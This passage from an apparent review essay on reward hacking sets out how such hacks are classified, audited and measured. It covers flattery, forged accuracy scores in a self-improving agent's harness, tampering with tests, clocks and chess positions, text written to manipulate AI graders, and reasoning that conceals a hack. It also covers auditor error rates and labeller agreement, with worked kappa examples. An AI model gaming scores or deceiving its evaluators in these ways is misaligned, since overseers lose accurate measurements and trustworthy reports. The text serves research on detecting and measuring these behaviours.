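In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the system exploits. At the feature level, it exploits surface traits associated with high scores, such as length or agreement. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that the scorer cannot distinguish from proper work, such as an invented chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer. At the evaluator level, it exploits the judge's weaknesses, such as by writing text that manipulates an AI grader. At the environment level, it interferes with tests, tools, logs or sensors.

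They argue that developers compress many aims into a few numbers, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score, and training then produces whichever is easier to learn. This explains the boat and GPT-4o cases well. The four levels also roughly match the verdicts above, because the altered clocks and the chess position belong at the environment level, and flattery at the feature level.

The survey distinguishes two kinds of flattery. A model may insert stock phrases of agreement, or it may build a whole argument to suit the user's beliefs and leave out the evidence against them. Wang and colleagues think simple penalties can fix the first kind but not the second. Calling both "specification gaming" would hide that difference from the people who have to fix them.

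Their account is less convincing where it treats the levels as escalating. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that combines data from eleven sources, puts reward tampering in its own category and expressly warns against reading the order of its categories as a scale of severity. The GPT-4o case supports that warning, since a feature-level hack did more harm than an edited chess position.

### Classifications by where the fault occurs

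*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) classifies changes to a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and connects it to tools, memory and tests. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting their own harness over many rounds. A bad edit can make a new version look better without improving it, and later versions can inherit that edit.

Each bad edit gets two labels. The first is the job of the affected part: running the agent, evaluating it, selecting a version, recording results or passing material to the next round. The second is which of seven obligations the edit breaks. These include that a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it, that a record matches what it represents, and that protected files stay intact. For example, an edit that replaces the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before saving it is a recording fault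 that breaks the obligation that a record matches what it represents.

Neither label depends on intent or on whether the edit helped the agent. An auditor can assign both by comparing the software before and after the change, which is an advantage over tests that require judging motives.

To test auditors, Wang, Zhang and Shao had a language model plant bad edits in real harness changes, each paired with a harmless edit in the same place. Claude Opus 5 correctly said whether an edit was tampering 90 percent of the time. It was much worse at labeling the kind of tampering, identifying the job correctly in only 48 percent of cases and the broken obligation in 50 percent, with missed edits counted as errors.

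They then used GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, to audit published runs of five systems. It flagged tampering in 18 percent of rounds for a system called AFlow, the lowest rate, and 85 percent for one called ADAS, the highest. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, some early faults remained at the end. The best final agents had an average of 5.2 of these faults in one system and 3.5 in the other.

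Those are an auditor's unconfirmed findings. In the earlier test, Luna missed a quarter of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one of them about 48 percent of the time. Ordinary edits are probably easier to clear than harmless ones made to resemble tampering, so the real error rate may be much lower. Still, AFlow's 18 percent could be mostly false alarms, though that explanation is less plausible for ADAS.

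This scheme fits the altered clocks (an evaluation fault) and the chess position (a protected file). The boat changed no software, so it does not fit. In the GPT-4o case, the most relevant change was made by OpenAI's own staff, who added user ratings and drew a conclusion from them that the ratings did not support. Here, applying the scheme identifies the organiser's fault faster than investigating the model's motives would.

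### What the sporting questions add

Both AI schemes describe a mechanism and help a developer find what needs repair. The questions from sport also cover permission, aim, failed attempts, responsibility and proof. Answering them shows why the boat and GPT-4o can share a label even though only GPT-4o's developer had ignored warnings, and why a model that merely repairs a faulty test hasn't cheated.

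AI researchers have started to draw some of these distinctions. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has an AI judge give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 is an "attempt", one that scores at least 0.85 is an exploit, and an exploit that also earns the reward counts as successful. Sports codes similarly separate an attempt from its effect, but the "attempt" tier here is broader than an attempt in sport because it includes looking for solution files, whereas Köllerer had already made his offers.

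*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a prohibited change to the tests as hacking even if the model's answer is correct, but does not count merely reading the tests. Tennis similarly punishes a corrupt offer even if nobody accepts it. A separate audit of the answers lets readers calculate the number of harmful outcomes. It is better to keep both counts, because they describe the model and the score respectively.

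### Rates that should stay separate

Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment a program runs in, and neglecting qualities nobody measures. They advise that these "should not be pooled into one rate".

Pooling METR's two sets of tasks would combine the 39 and 8 detected attempts into 47 in 1,215 runs, or 3.9 percent. That figure describes neither set, and it depends mostly on how many runs METR happened to do on each. Weighting the sets equally would give a combined rate of 15.6 percent with no change in o3's behaviour.

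A model's hacking rate in one setting is also a poor guide to its rate in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with four types of planted loophole. Rates varied widely between types and even within the same type, partly because some loopholes were easier to find.

Ulurmak and Kurban say a report should state what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how someone decided that a run was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed. The METR and Palisade cases also need separate counts of attempts and successes, since a single figure for "cheating" could mean either o1-preview's 37 percent attempt rate or its 6 percent success rate.

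### Do two people choose the same label?

A classification is of little use if the labels depend on who applies it. The simplest test is to have two people separately label the same episodes, using the same written definitions, and compare their labels.

The percentage of matching labels exaggerates how well they agree, because some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the formula as

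κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of matches and Pₑ the share expected by chance.

Suppose two people label 100 episodes and agree on 80. Each calls 60 of them gaming and 40 tampering. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said gaming in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of cases and tampering in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so Pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is then

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58.

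They have achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The uncertainty is large because there are only 100 episodes, and a rough 95 percent interval is 0.42 to 0.75.

When one label is rare, kappa can be near zero even though two people agree on most episodes. Suppose each person calls two of the 100 episodes tampering, but they choose different ones. They agree on 96 percent of the episodes, and kappa is about −0.02. The high percentage is misleading, because they didn't agree on any case of tampering. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports similar kappa values for an AI judge and human labellers on two uncommon violations, although the same judge reached 0.85 on forbidden file reading. A test of the scheme should therefore include plenty of episodes of both kinds.

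Published studies report good agreement on whether a run is a hack at all. The two AI judges used by Prasad and colleagues agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. Kappa fell to 0.52 on the one task where the data contained nothing to learn. On that task, the judges had to accept that reading the answers was not a hack if the agent's final solution did not depend on them, and one judge flagged nearly twice as many runs as the other. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports kappas of 0.70 and 0.78 between an AI monitor and human labels for one model on two sets of programming problems.

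Three labellers can also agree closely. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three AI reviewers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Kappa for whether to flag or clear a submission was 0.82 in one experiment and 0.76 in another. These figures do not cover agreement on the finer labels, which reviewers could use to mark a hack as merely attempted or to say that they were uncertain.

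Labels about honesty are less reliable. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a human annotator judged whether a model's reasoning admitted a hack or concealed it. They agreed on 87 percent of 150 episodes (kappa 0.70). But GPT-5.5 labelled 35 percent of its full set of 491 episodes deceptive, while the human labelled 24 percent of the 150 deceptive. A developer using GPT-5.5's labels could report a deception rate about 1.5 times as high as a developer using the human's.

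These figures don't test the distinction between gaming and tampering. To test it, two people should answer the questions about permission, causal path, intent and effect separately before they give a verdict. If they agree that GPT-4o's users pressed the buttons freely but disagree about what a thumbs-up was meant to measure, the definition of the score needs revising, and more evidence about the model won't help. After revising the definitions, they should label new episodes, because agreement on the old ones may only show that they remember the discussion.

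Two people can also agree on the wrong label, so where possible their labels need an independent check, such as a second clock, a replay of the chess moves or a test on data the model has never seen.
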